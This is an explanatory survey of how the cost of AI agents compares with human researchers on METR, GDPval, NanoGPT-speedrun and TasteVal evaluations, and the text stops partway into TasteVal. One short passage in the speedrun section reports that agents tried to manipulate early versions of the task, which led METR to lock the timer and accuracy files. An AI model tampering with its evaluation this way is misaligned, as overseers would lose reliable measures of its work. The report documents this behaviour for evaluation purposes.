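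Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of the LLM Foundry script to 47 seconds, half the reference solution's 94 seconds. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline score, but halving the time doesn't double the score. If 300 seconds scores 0 and 94 seconds scores 1, then 47 seconds scores about 1.2 on a linear scale and 1.6 on a logarithmic one.

Google DeepMind uses these results to judge whether a model is approaching a capability level that requires stronger safeguards. It defines one such level as full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". RE-Bench with a 32-hour limit does not test the cost condition. An agent could pass at a price no research team would pay, or fail when it could have passed with a larger budget that was still cheaper than the team. The company does account for inference costs in its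 cybersecurity tests, and on that basis Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it.

### Single human thresholds in system cards

Recent system cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of new models, often replace the human curve with a single threshold, such as the result an expert would reach in 8 or 40 hours. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on AI research tasks that included speeding up kernels, training a language model and writing a compiler. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the later Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

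A threshold costs much less to use than a human curve, because the evaluator doesn't need dozens of experts for every test. But it specifies only the human side of the comparison. RE-Bench's 2024 agents fell just short of the experts' eight-hour score whether they had 8 hours (about $123) or 64 hours (about $984). Reporting only a pass or fail would hide such differences in spending. A pass at 40 hours also doesn't show whether an expert would be ahead again after 80.

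Comparing a model with earlier models is a less direct way to compare it with humans. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument is sound if Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but it does not show what Sonnet 5 could do for the price of a research engineer.

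## Whether agents are getting dearer relative to the people they replace

On RE-Bench in 2024, an eight-hour agent run cost about a fifteenth of an expert's pay. Agents can now do longer tasks, but they also use more tokens, so their cost relative to people could have risen or fallen. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time-horizon tests, where every task has a human working time that can be used to price the human work.

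### METR's tasks and what the runs cost

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for a graphics chip takes 8 hours. For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and used the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then fitted a curve for each agent:

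chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

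The paper also compares the cost of the runs with human pay, using $143.61 an hour, the average for a mid-level engineer at Google. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have been paid at that rate, or less than $14.36 for a one-hour task. Kwa and colleagues concluded that agents could spend much more on inference and still compete with people on price. Their comparison leaves out failed runs, and it does not show whether newer models cost more than older ones relative to human pay.

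For 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current set, the human time was estimated by an expert rather than measured, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

### Ord's argument that hourly costs are rising

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), pointed out that METR's trend leaves out what the longer tasks cost. If horizons and costs both triple every year, agents stay equally expensive relative to people. If costs grow faster, each new record is less economical than the last, and practical use falls further behind METR's trend.

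Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task at its 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. The hours are those a person would need, so an agent that costs $20 to run on a two-hour human task has an hourly cost of $10, however quickly it finishes.

METR's total spending could not supply this figure. METR lets agents run until their performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, because it wants to know the best they can do. Ord therefore used a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches at different spending limits, and marked two points on each curve:

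- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. Below it, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and above it by less.
- The saturation point is where a 1% longer horizon takes 10% more spending. At that rate, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by only 7%, so the hourly cost nearly doubles. Ord acknowledges that the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary.

The human engineers on the same chart cost about $120 an hour.

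| Model | Hourly cost at a cheap point on the curve | Hourly cost near the end of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of the final plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

For GPT-5, these rates imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon, so spending rises about 25-fold while the horizon grows less than threefold. At its full horizon, o3 costs nearly three times as much as the engineer and fails half the time.

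Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending on inference.

The evidence has gaps, most of which Ord lists. The chart covers few models, Ord fitted no trend line, and the plots show hourly cost against horizon, not release date. Some curves also jump at the end because some models give no answer until their budget has almost run out. The prices for the OpenAI models also looked suspiciously high. METR had estimated them from the price of o1, an older and expensive model, much as ARC Prize had used other models' prices for o3-preview. If the true prices were a fifth as high, o3's $350 would be $70 and GPT-5's $120 would be $24, both well below the engineer's rate.

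### A reply using individual runs

A reply published in 2026 uses METR's public records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. It calculates the ratio of agent cost to human pay for successful runs and makes three checks.

The first covers tasks close to each model's horizon, between 0.79 and 1.29 times its length. Among successful runs on these tasks, the median cost ratio is about 3% for current frontier models, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. At $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 per hour of human work.

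The second check tests whether a few expensive successes on long tasks are raising horizons. If they were, cost ratios among successful runs would rise with task length. They fall instead, but the author thinks this is probably because models only solve the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

The third check limits spending. The author defines an affordable time horizon as the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of solving within a set fraction of the human cost:

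chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success is within the limit

Suppose an agent solves 70% of one-hour tasks, and 80% of those successes are within the limit. It then solves 56% of one-hour tasks within the limit, so tasks of that length are inside the affordable horizon. If it solves 55% of two-hour tasks, and 85% of those successes are within the limit, it solves only about 47% within the limit, so two-hour tasks are outside the horizon.

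Since 2024, the affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether agents' cost is limited to a quarter of human cost, to 1/32 of it, or not at all. The 1/32 limit is $3.75 per hour of human work at Ord's rate. The strictest limits exclude some models, but enough recent ones remain that the trend is almost as fast.

### Why the two methods give such different prices

According to the reply's figures, GPT-5 solves tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. The reply's author attributes the gap to Ord dividing a budget large enough for long tasks by a shorter horizon. A time horizon is a single number fitted to results on tasks of every length. Raising the spending limit lets the agent finish some tasks of four hours or more, and those successes raise the fitted horizon even if it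 stays well below four hours.

Suppose an agent costs $5 per human hour on every task it solves. To reach its full horizon of 1.6 hours, it must solve some four-hour tasks, so the budget has to be $20. Ord's method divides this budget by the horizon and gives $12.50 an hour, even though the agent never costs more than $5 an hour. The budget must also cover the most expensive of the successful runs that count, and typical runs cost much less. The author estimates the total overstatement at between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model. An error that varies this much could also create or hide a trend across models.

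This is a strong objection to reading Ord's figures as the price of an hour's work. The figures are still useful for estimating how high the spending limit must be for a model to reach the horizon METR reports.

### How well the reply holds up

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, which tend to be cheap. At a 50% horizon, a buyer also pays for about one failure per success. The ratio is then 6% if a failure costs as much as a success, and 15% if it costs four times as much. The author found that including failures raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on tasks they fail, and changed it little for most other models.

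The affordable horizon handles this problem better because its spending limit also applies to failed attempts. If each attempt can cost at most 1/32 of the human price and half of them succeed, the cost per success, including failures, is at most 1/16 of the human price.

The token prices are a weaker point. METR's records give only the total tokens for each run, so the estimate multiplies that total by the average of the model's input and output prices. This average is too high for agents, because most of their tokens are input, which is cheaper. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price source used in the estimate listed $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, an average of $18, while Anthropic charged $3 and $15. If 95% of the tokens were input, the cost at Anthropic's prices was $3.60 per million, a fifth of the estimate. The author checked the method against a few runs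 whose exact cost METR had recorded and considered it a reasonable approximation.

An error in this direction makes agents look more expensive than they are, so the finding that they were much cheaper than people is fairly safe. The finding of no trend is less safe. Newer models write more reasoning tokens, which are charged as output, so the average price may be more accurate for them than for older models. Correcting the older models' costs downwards could reveal a rise, though discounts for cached input could have the opposite effect.

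METR also used different scaffolds for different models. Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a simple scaffold that generates one command at a time, but they ran o1 in Triframe, which writes a plan, proposes six actions and scores each twice before acting. Some of o1's high cost therefore comes from METR's choice of scaffold. The reply's author thinks scaffolds would have to change costs many times over to affect the trend, but a scaffold like Triframe might change a single model's cost by that much.

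Neither side's data come from agents that were trying to save money. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that METR's curves come from cutting runs off early, so they probably understate what agents can achieve on a small budget. Ord accepted this point.

### Larger tasks or more spending per hour of work

Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons the cost of a run can rise. The agent may be doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may cost more for each hour of human work it replaces. The table gives a hypothetical example with a person who costs $120 an hour.

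| Agent | Human time for the task | Cost of the run | Cost per human hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $4 | $4 | 3% |
| New model, larger task only | 4 hours | $16 | $4 | 3% |
| New model, more spending per hour | 4 hours | $64 | $16 | 13% |

The kind of progress shown in the second row can continue without making agents less competitive. In the third row, the cost ratio has risen fourfold. Two more such steps would raise it to 53% and then 213%, so buyers would soon stop paying for this kind of progress. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks, but he illustrated the idea with invented data. The reply's first and third checks come closest to testing that view, and they support it for METR's tasks.

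Ord's saturation points come from the part of each curve where extra spending achieves least, so they are bound to look expensive, while the figures in the reply come from typical successes near the horizon. A model can have a typical cost ratio of 3% and still need a very large budget to add the last few minutes to its horizon.

In the discussion that followed, Ord argued that even when a new model beats an old one at every budget, its sweet spot and saturation point can have a higher hourly cost. This is possible for the saturation point, which can move to a more expensive part of the curve, but not for the sweet spot, where hourly cost is lowest. If the new model reaches at least as long a horizon for the same money, its hourly cost at the old model's sweet spot budget is no higher than the old minimum. So if the lowest hourly cost rises, the old model must still be cheaper for some tasks.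 Ord's charts contain such cases, since o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets.

Part of the dispute is about the future. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected METR's horizons to keep rising, partly because of higher spending on inference, and predicted an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to a related essay by Ord, arguing that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so a high price at launch would be temporary.

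METR's tasks may not show whether newer models are getting more expensive relative to people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. Other evidence on long tasks suggests that the ratio of agent cost to human cost is higher than 3%. Claude Mythos Preview cost an estimated $35 per expert hour on The Last Ones, which is 29% of Ord's $120, although the estimate includes failed runs.

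### Retrying tasks beyond the horizon

A cost ratio of 3% seems to allow many retries. *Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope model from early 2026, explains why retries may not extend an agent's range very far. If the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. The cost of a success relative to a person is then

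r × 2^(t/h)

where r is the cost of one attempt divided by the human cost. With r at 3%, the agent stops being cheaper at about five times its horizon. Halving the price of tokens adds only one more horizon, so better reliability extends the range much more than lower prices do.

Assuming a constant risk of failure may be too pessimistic. Ord thinks Gus Hamilton is probably right that the risk falls as a task goes on. With the curve Ord suggested instead, the exponent becomes (t/h)^0.6 and the limit rises from five horizons to about fifteen.

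On either assumption, the agent succeeds about once in 33 attempts at that limit, and someone has to identify the successful attempt. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, which METR's results contradict. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying helps.

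### Adding review and rework

METR can score its tasks automatically, but in most jobs a person has to check the result, so an agent that costs 3% as much as a person saves less than 97%. One bug in METR's own software took a maintainer, who knew the code, 5 minutes to fix and an outside contractor 81 minutes. At $143.61 an hour, the maintainer's time cost $12 and the contractor's $194. An agent that costs 3% as much as the contractor would cost about $6, half the maintainer's price. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to judge a submission, which adds $8 and makes the agent more expensive than the maintainer. Easy bugs take less time to judge than average, so the true difference may be smaller, or the agent may even be cheaper.

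Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, include this work in their cost formula. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing documents, spreadsheets and slides. Experts compared the work of models and people on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. If a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the model's work is not good enough, the expected cost is

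M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the review, H is the cost of a person doing the task, and w is the model's win rate, the share of tasks on which graders preferred its work to the person's. On average, the human work took 404 minutes and cost $361, and a review took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents a task and won 39% of the time, so the expected cost was

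$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

That saves 15%, although GPT-5 alone cost only 1/474 as much as the person. Making the model free would save less than a dollar, while halving the review time would save $43. Trying the model saves money only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is 24% here.

The professional could also ask for another attempt before taking over. If every attempt has a 39% chance of winning, the expected cost falls to $274 with two attempts and to about $222 with no limit. If GPT-5 instead wins 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is still 39% and one attempt still costs $307. Allowing a second attempt then raises the expected cost to $329, because the professional reviews two failed attempts on every task GPT-5 can't win. Patwardhan and colleagues expect the equal-chance calculation to overstate the cost of retrying, since a professional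 can improve the instructions after a failed attempt and will review the next one faster.

Requiring a win is also a strict standard. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and the rest as usable or better than the human work. If the buyer accepts all usable work, the success rate is about 82% and the expected cost falls to roughly $150.

About 3% of the losses, or about 1.8% of all tasks, involved catastrophic errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The formula assigns no cost to the damage from these errors. If reviewers missed one in ten of them and each missed error cost $30,000 on average, the $54 saving per task would disappear. The formula also leaves out human mistakes and the cost of reviewing human work, so it does not consistently favour either side.

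GDPval also allows a direct comparison of older and newer models on the same tasks:

| Model | Win rate | Cost of the model per task | Expected cost with review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 |

Because the tasks are the same, the elevenfold increase in model cost from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raises spending per hour of human work, which is the kind of increase that worries Ord. The expected cost of getting the work done still fell by almost a quarter, because the better model left less for people to redo. Another tenfold increase in model cost, with no improvement in quality, would add only about $7 to GPT-5's $307. A hundredfold increase would add $75, making it cheaper to give the task to a person from the start.

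## The NanoGPT speedrun and the budget at which humans become cheaper

A GDPval task ends when a professional accepts the result, but research on training methods has no such end point because more work can usually make a program a little faster. An agent may achieve a lot with its first thousand dollars and almost nothing with its tenth, so how it compares with a person depends on the budget. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues at METR estimated the budget at which people overtake agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

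### The contest

Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it predicts unseen web text to a fixed accuracy. They all use eight H100 chips and can change almost anything about the model and how it trains. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, in 82 successive records.

Work on the speedrun resembles what AI companies do when they train large models. Companies later used Muon, an optimizer (the rule for updating a model's weights) that came out of the speedrun, to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

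METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where the idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work sped it up another 3.0 times, and inventions a further 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. One of these agents, Station, found that a setting had had no effect in the compiled code for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate, though not very different from recent human ones. The teams did not disclose how much compute their agents used, and nobody knows how many attempts failed. METR therefore had to run agents itself to compare them with people at a stated cost.

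### Expenditure horizon and cost saving

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget x at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x). Agents tend to lead at small budgets and people at large ones, as on RE-Bench, so the horizon is normally where the two curves cross.

A laboratory saves the most by switching from the agent to people before the horizon, at the point where the next dollar brings the same improvement from either. METR calls the amount saved up to that point the cost saving. At the horizon, the agent has achieved exactly what a person would have achieved for the same money, so the laboratory has saved nothing.

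For example, a person might charge $2,500 for each 1% speedup, while an agent finds 1% with its first $500 and another 0.3% with the next $2,750. After $500, the agent has saved $2,000, because the person would have charged $2,500 for the same speedup. The horizon is $3,250, where the agent saves nothing because the person would have charged the same amount for 1.3%. If the agent had found the whole 1.3% for $50, the horizon would still be $3,250, but the saving would be $3,200.

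METR considers the cost saving the better measure of an agent's economic value, but chose the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

### What a 1% speedup costs in human labour

In interviews, METR asked two contributors, who together hold 25 of the 82 records, how long six of those records had taken. The answers ranged from 5 to 40 hours and totaled 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. The contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The speedup per hour varied widely, with one 5-hour record bringing 1.3% and a 16-hour record only 0.3%.

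To cover all the records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 read each record's code changes, discussion and logs, and estimate how many hours one experienced engineer would have needed, including dead ends. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the model's total was 37% too low, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

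This correction is uncertain because it is based on only six records. The 95% confidence interval for the factor is 1.07 to 2.62, or roughly $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The judge was also unreliable on individual records, and estimated about 7 hours for one that had taken its contributor 40.

The largest omission is probably time spent thinking. METR did not count the approximately 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending over the year on thinking about ideas and discussing them with others. This adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the contributors reported. If others work the same way, a 1% speedup costs closer to $5,000. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

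METR counted hardware costs for agents but not for humans. Including them would raise the human cost by only 7%. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, or about $280 per record. At the average speedup of the six records, that is around $170 per 1% of speedup.

The cost of a 1% speedup stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line. However, METR doubted that the rate would hold over a wider range.

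### What the agents achieved

METR started six models from record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds in March 2026. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days. Experiments took about 70–90% of the money in most runs. The agents always had 32 H100 chips available, which METR thinks they used inefficiently.

METR discarded earlier runs that started from record 12 because Opus 4.7 recalled later records by number and applied them. The new runs started from record 78, and none of the models showed any knowledge of the records after it. But the code at record 78 already contained improvements found by agents, which probably left less for the next agent to find.

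METR also had to prevent cheating, because agents had tried to manipulate early versions of the task. It put the timer and the accuracy test in files the agents could not edit, and checked that the model was untrained when the timer started.

Luck was another source of false progress. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will record some fast times by chance, and its best time can keep improving even if the code is no faster. When METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, all the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were $0.

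The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the starting code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, each saving roughly a second on an 85-second run. The highest horizon, $3,300, would buy 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. METR estimates that the 82 records took people about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. It concluded that agents working alone had so far done little to advance the speedrun.

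Some of the improvements would not survive review. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two leading models' ideas good enough to merge into the shared code:

| Change | Model | Speedup | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter training schedule, with more of it on long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Faster loading of training data | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Good |
| Shorter attention window in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
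| Training past the end of the schedule until the model hits the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Freezing part of the model just before it reaches the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

The maintainer called GPT-5.5's data loading the "coolest one" of the batch, but said most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs" that would help little on other models.

The acceptable changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those changes alone give gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. A person would charge $2,250 and $1,250 for gains of that size, so the horizons could be no higher than these amounts.

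### How much the horizon depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons for three assumptions about human work. Dividing each horizon by the assumed price gives the speedup at which the agent and the person are level:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
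| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 has a longer horizon than Opus 4.8 when human work is cheap, at $1,000 per 1%, but a shorter one in the other two cases. At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake both agents almost immediately, before either has found its main improvements, so the ranking depends on which agent made a small gain first.

Between the second and third rows, the human price rises fourfold and the horizons rise about as much, while the speedups hardly change. Both agents had nearly stopped improving by then, so the horizon is roughly their final speedup multiplied by the human price. The final speedup, about 1–1.5%, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an estimate of human hours. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit for a run, so it seems to rest on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found little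 more after reaching the limit.

METR argues that a more efficient scaffold would not change the horizons dramatically, and the same arithmetic supports this. Even if Opus 4.8 had found its entire 1.5% for free, the horizon would rise only from $3,300 to $3,750, which is what a person would charge for the same result. The cost saving could grow from a small sum to nearly $3,750, so it is a better measure of whether cheaper experiments make agents more useful.

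### The apple-picking model

If an agent does better than a person with $1,000, it seems that running it ten times should beat a person with $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent picks faster but reaches only the lower ones. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

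λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and r_H and r_A are the rates per dollar at which people and agents find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

In the table's example, the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds those at ten times a person's rate per dollar (r_H is 0.1 and r_A is 1 per $1,000).

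| Budget | Apples picked by a person | Apples picked by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 35% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |

The agent gains 25 points from its first $1,000 but only 10 from its second, because it is searching among the same easy improvements again. Running a second copy of the agent has the same effect. The person overtakes the agent at about $5,100, which is the expenditure horizon.

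Someone with a large budget should switch to people well before that. The returns on the next dollar are equal when spending on the agent reaches

(1 / r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H))

or about $1,800 in this example. By then the agent has picked a third of the apples. A person would need about $4,050 to pick as many, so the cost saving is roughly $2,250.

An agent's horizon depends on who did the earlier work. Earlier human work removes low and high apples equally, so it doesn't change how agents compare with people, but earlier work by agents removes only low apples. In the example, once somebody has spent $2,000 on an agent, only 8% of the remaining apples are within its reach. A person then picks faster than another agent of the same type from the first dollar, so that agent's horizon is zero. METR's horizons therefore describe an agent on a particular version of the code, and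 a low value may partly reflect what earlier agents had already found.

A better AI model can find harder improvements, so its release brings another burst of progress. After the burst, people continue to make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with economic models in which AI speeds up research permanently.

If agents can find every available improvement, and find them faster than people, the two curves never cross and there is no horizon, meaning no budget at which humans become cheaper. METR notes that if this held across all frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. Evaluators could then describe agents by the dollar cost of another 1% improvement, as they now describe people.

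The model simplifies real research by assuming that human discoveries don't create new openings for agents and that agents don't help people work faster. It also treats thinking as the only input, although experiments accounted for most of the spending in METR's runs.

### Can agents do tasks only at more than human cost?

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) claims that agents can usually either do a task for less than a person would charge or not do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. If so, spending on agents solves many problems cheaply but further spending solves few more, so its returns diminish faster than the returns on human work.

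The amount companies spend on agents is therefore a poor measure of how much agents contribute. A company should keep spending until the last dollar brings in one dollar of value. At that point, the ratio of total spending to total value equals the elasticity, the percentage by which value grows when spending grows by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people. A company that gets $10 million of value from each would then spend $1 million on agents and $5 million on people.

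The low cost ratios on METR's time-horizon tasks fit Cunningham's claim. The ARC Prize results do not, because o3-preview and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at several times a person's price. Evaluators may also overlook other tasks where agents succeed at more than a person's price, because few tests let an agent spend as much as a person would cost. The evidence supports the claim better as a tendency in software work than as a general rule.

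### Results with later models

METR's runs are already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that they did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. No published estimate of the expenditure horizon covers these models, but there is evidence on a related task.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the speedrun, in August 2026. On this track, contestants mainly change the optimizer and its settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target, however long each step takes. The agents had eight H200 chips and no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600.

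The table uses the data in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* to show how much of that 690-step gap each model closed:

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

The newer models did much better than the two that led METR's test, even in the same number of hours. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were 35 steps apart after 24 hours, but two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps, so their order is uncertain. Fable 5 doubled its result after the first day. If it kept improving for that long on the main track, its expenditure horizon would probably be well above $3,300.

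These percentages can't be converted into a horizon because Prime Intellect did not estimate what the human record had cost. The task was also easier than METR's in one respect, because the agents started far behind the human record and could progress by rediscovering known methods, whereas METR's agents started from a recent record. According to Prime Intellect, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the stronger models stood out mainly for testing ideas more carefully. In a similar test by the company Intology, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

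Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in May. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time, which was 2,990. The runs used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $2 an hour, not counting tokens.

Both agents built on ideas that people had published during the contest. When Prime Intellect required them to propose new ideas instead, neither improved on the starting recipe. This fits the apple-picking model, in which agents run out of improvements within their reach. But the results contradict the simplifying assumption that human discoveries open up nothing new for agents, because each new human idea gave the agents something to tune and combine.

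### When human progress comes in jumps

In its human line, METR assumes that money spent on people buys steady progress. It did from January 2025 to April 2026, when no record cut the time by more than 8%. By October 2026 the record stood at 67.56 seconds. Two much larger cuts followed, the first to 39.9 seconds and the second to 6.7 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the second.

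Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. This one entry reduced the time by 83%, slightly more than all the records since January 2025 combined.

A reduction that large equals about 178 successive gains of 1%, which would cost $440,000 in labour at METR's rate. METR estimated that the first 82 records combined cost only $250,000, so Brunborg's entry probably cost far less than the rate implies. If people have even a small chance of finding something like it, the average return on human work is much higher than a run of ordinary records suggests, and the true horizons of METR's agents are shorter. METR had warned that its method works best on problems where progress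 is fairly smooth.

### People working with agents

The horizon compares an agent alone with a person alone, but many researchers now use agents as assistants. METR expects a third curve, for people and agents together, to lie above the other two if people use agents well. It also cites evidence that AI assistance can make people less productive.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) measured two points on such curves. METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the roughly 3.6 hours saved are worth about $540, less any difference in what the two models and their experiments cost. Both groups had an AI assistant, so the study measured the value of the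 newer model over the older one, not the value of having an assistant at all.

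## TasteVal: equal experiment compute, unequal spending

In METR's speedrun test, each agent paid for tokens and experiments out of a single dollar budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead gave people and models the same experiment compute, 40 hours on one H100 chip, and let their other spending differ.

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal sets the problem in advance, so it tests only design and interpretation. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* makes a similar distinction between strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). It also points out that a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same number of GPU-hours.

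### How a run works

The person or model under test acts as the Researcher, who describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and returns a report. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. The Researcher never sees the code, so programming skill should not affect the score.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks unpublished so that solutions do not end up in training data. They published one other task, which they wrote but left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and the score depends on how well a small model trained on the selection predicts unseen text. A first experiment might give each language an equal share, and later ones might filter out spam and navigation menus. The Researcher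 sees a score on validation data after each submission, but the final result uses a hidden test set.

Only the time the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours. A Researcher can think for any length of time between experiments, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, made six runs per task.

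### The compute multiplier

The main measure compares the computing that each side needs for the same score:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert baseline needs / GPU-hours the model needs

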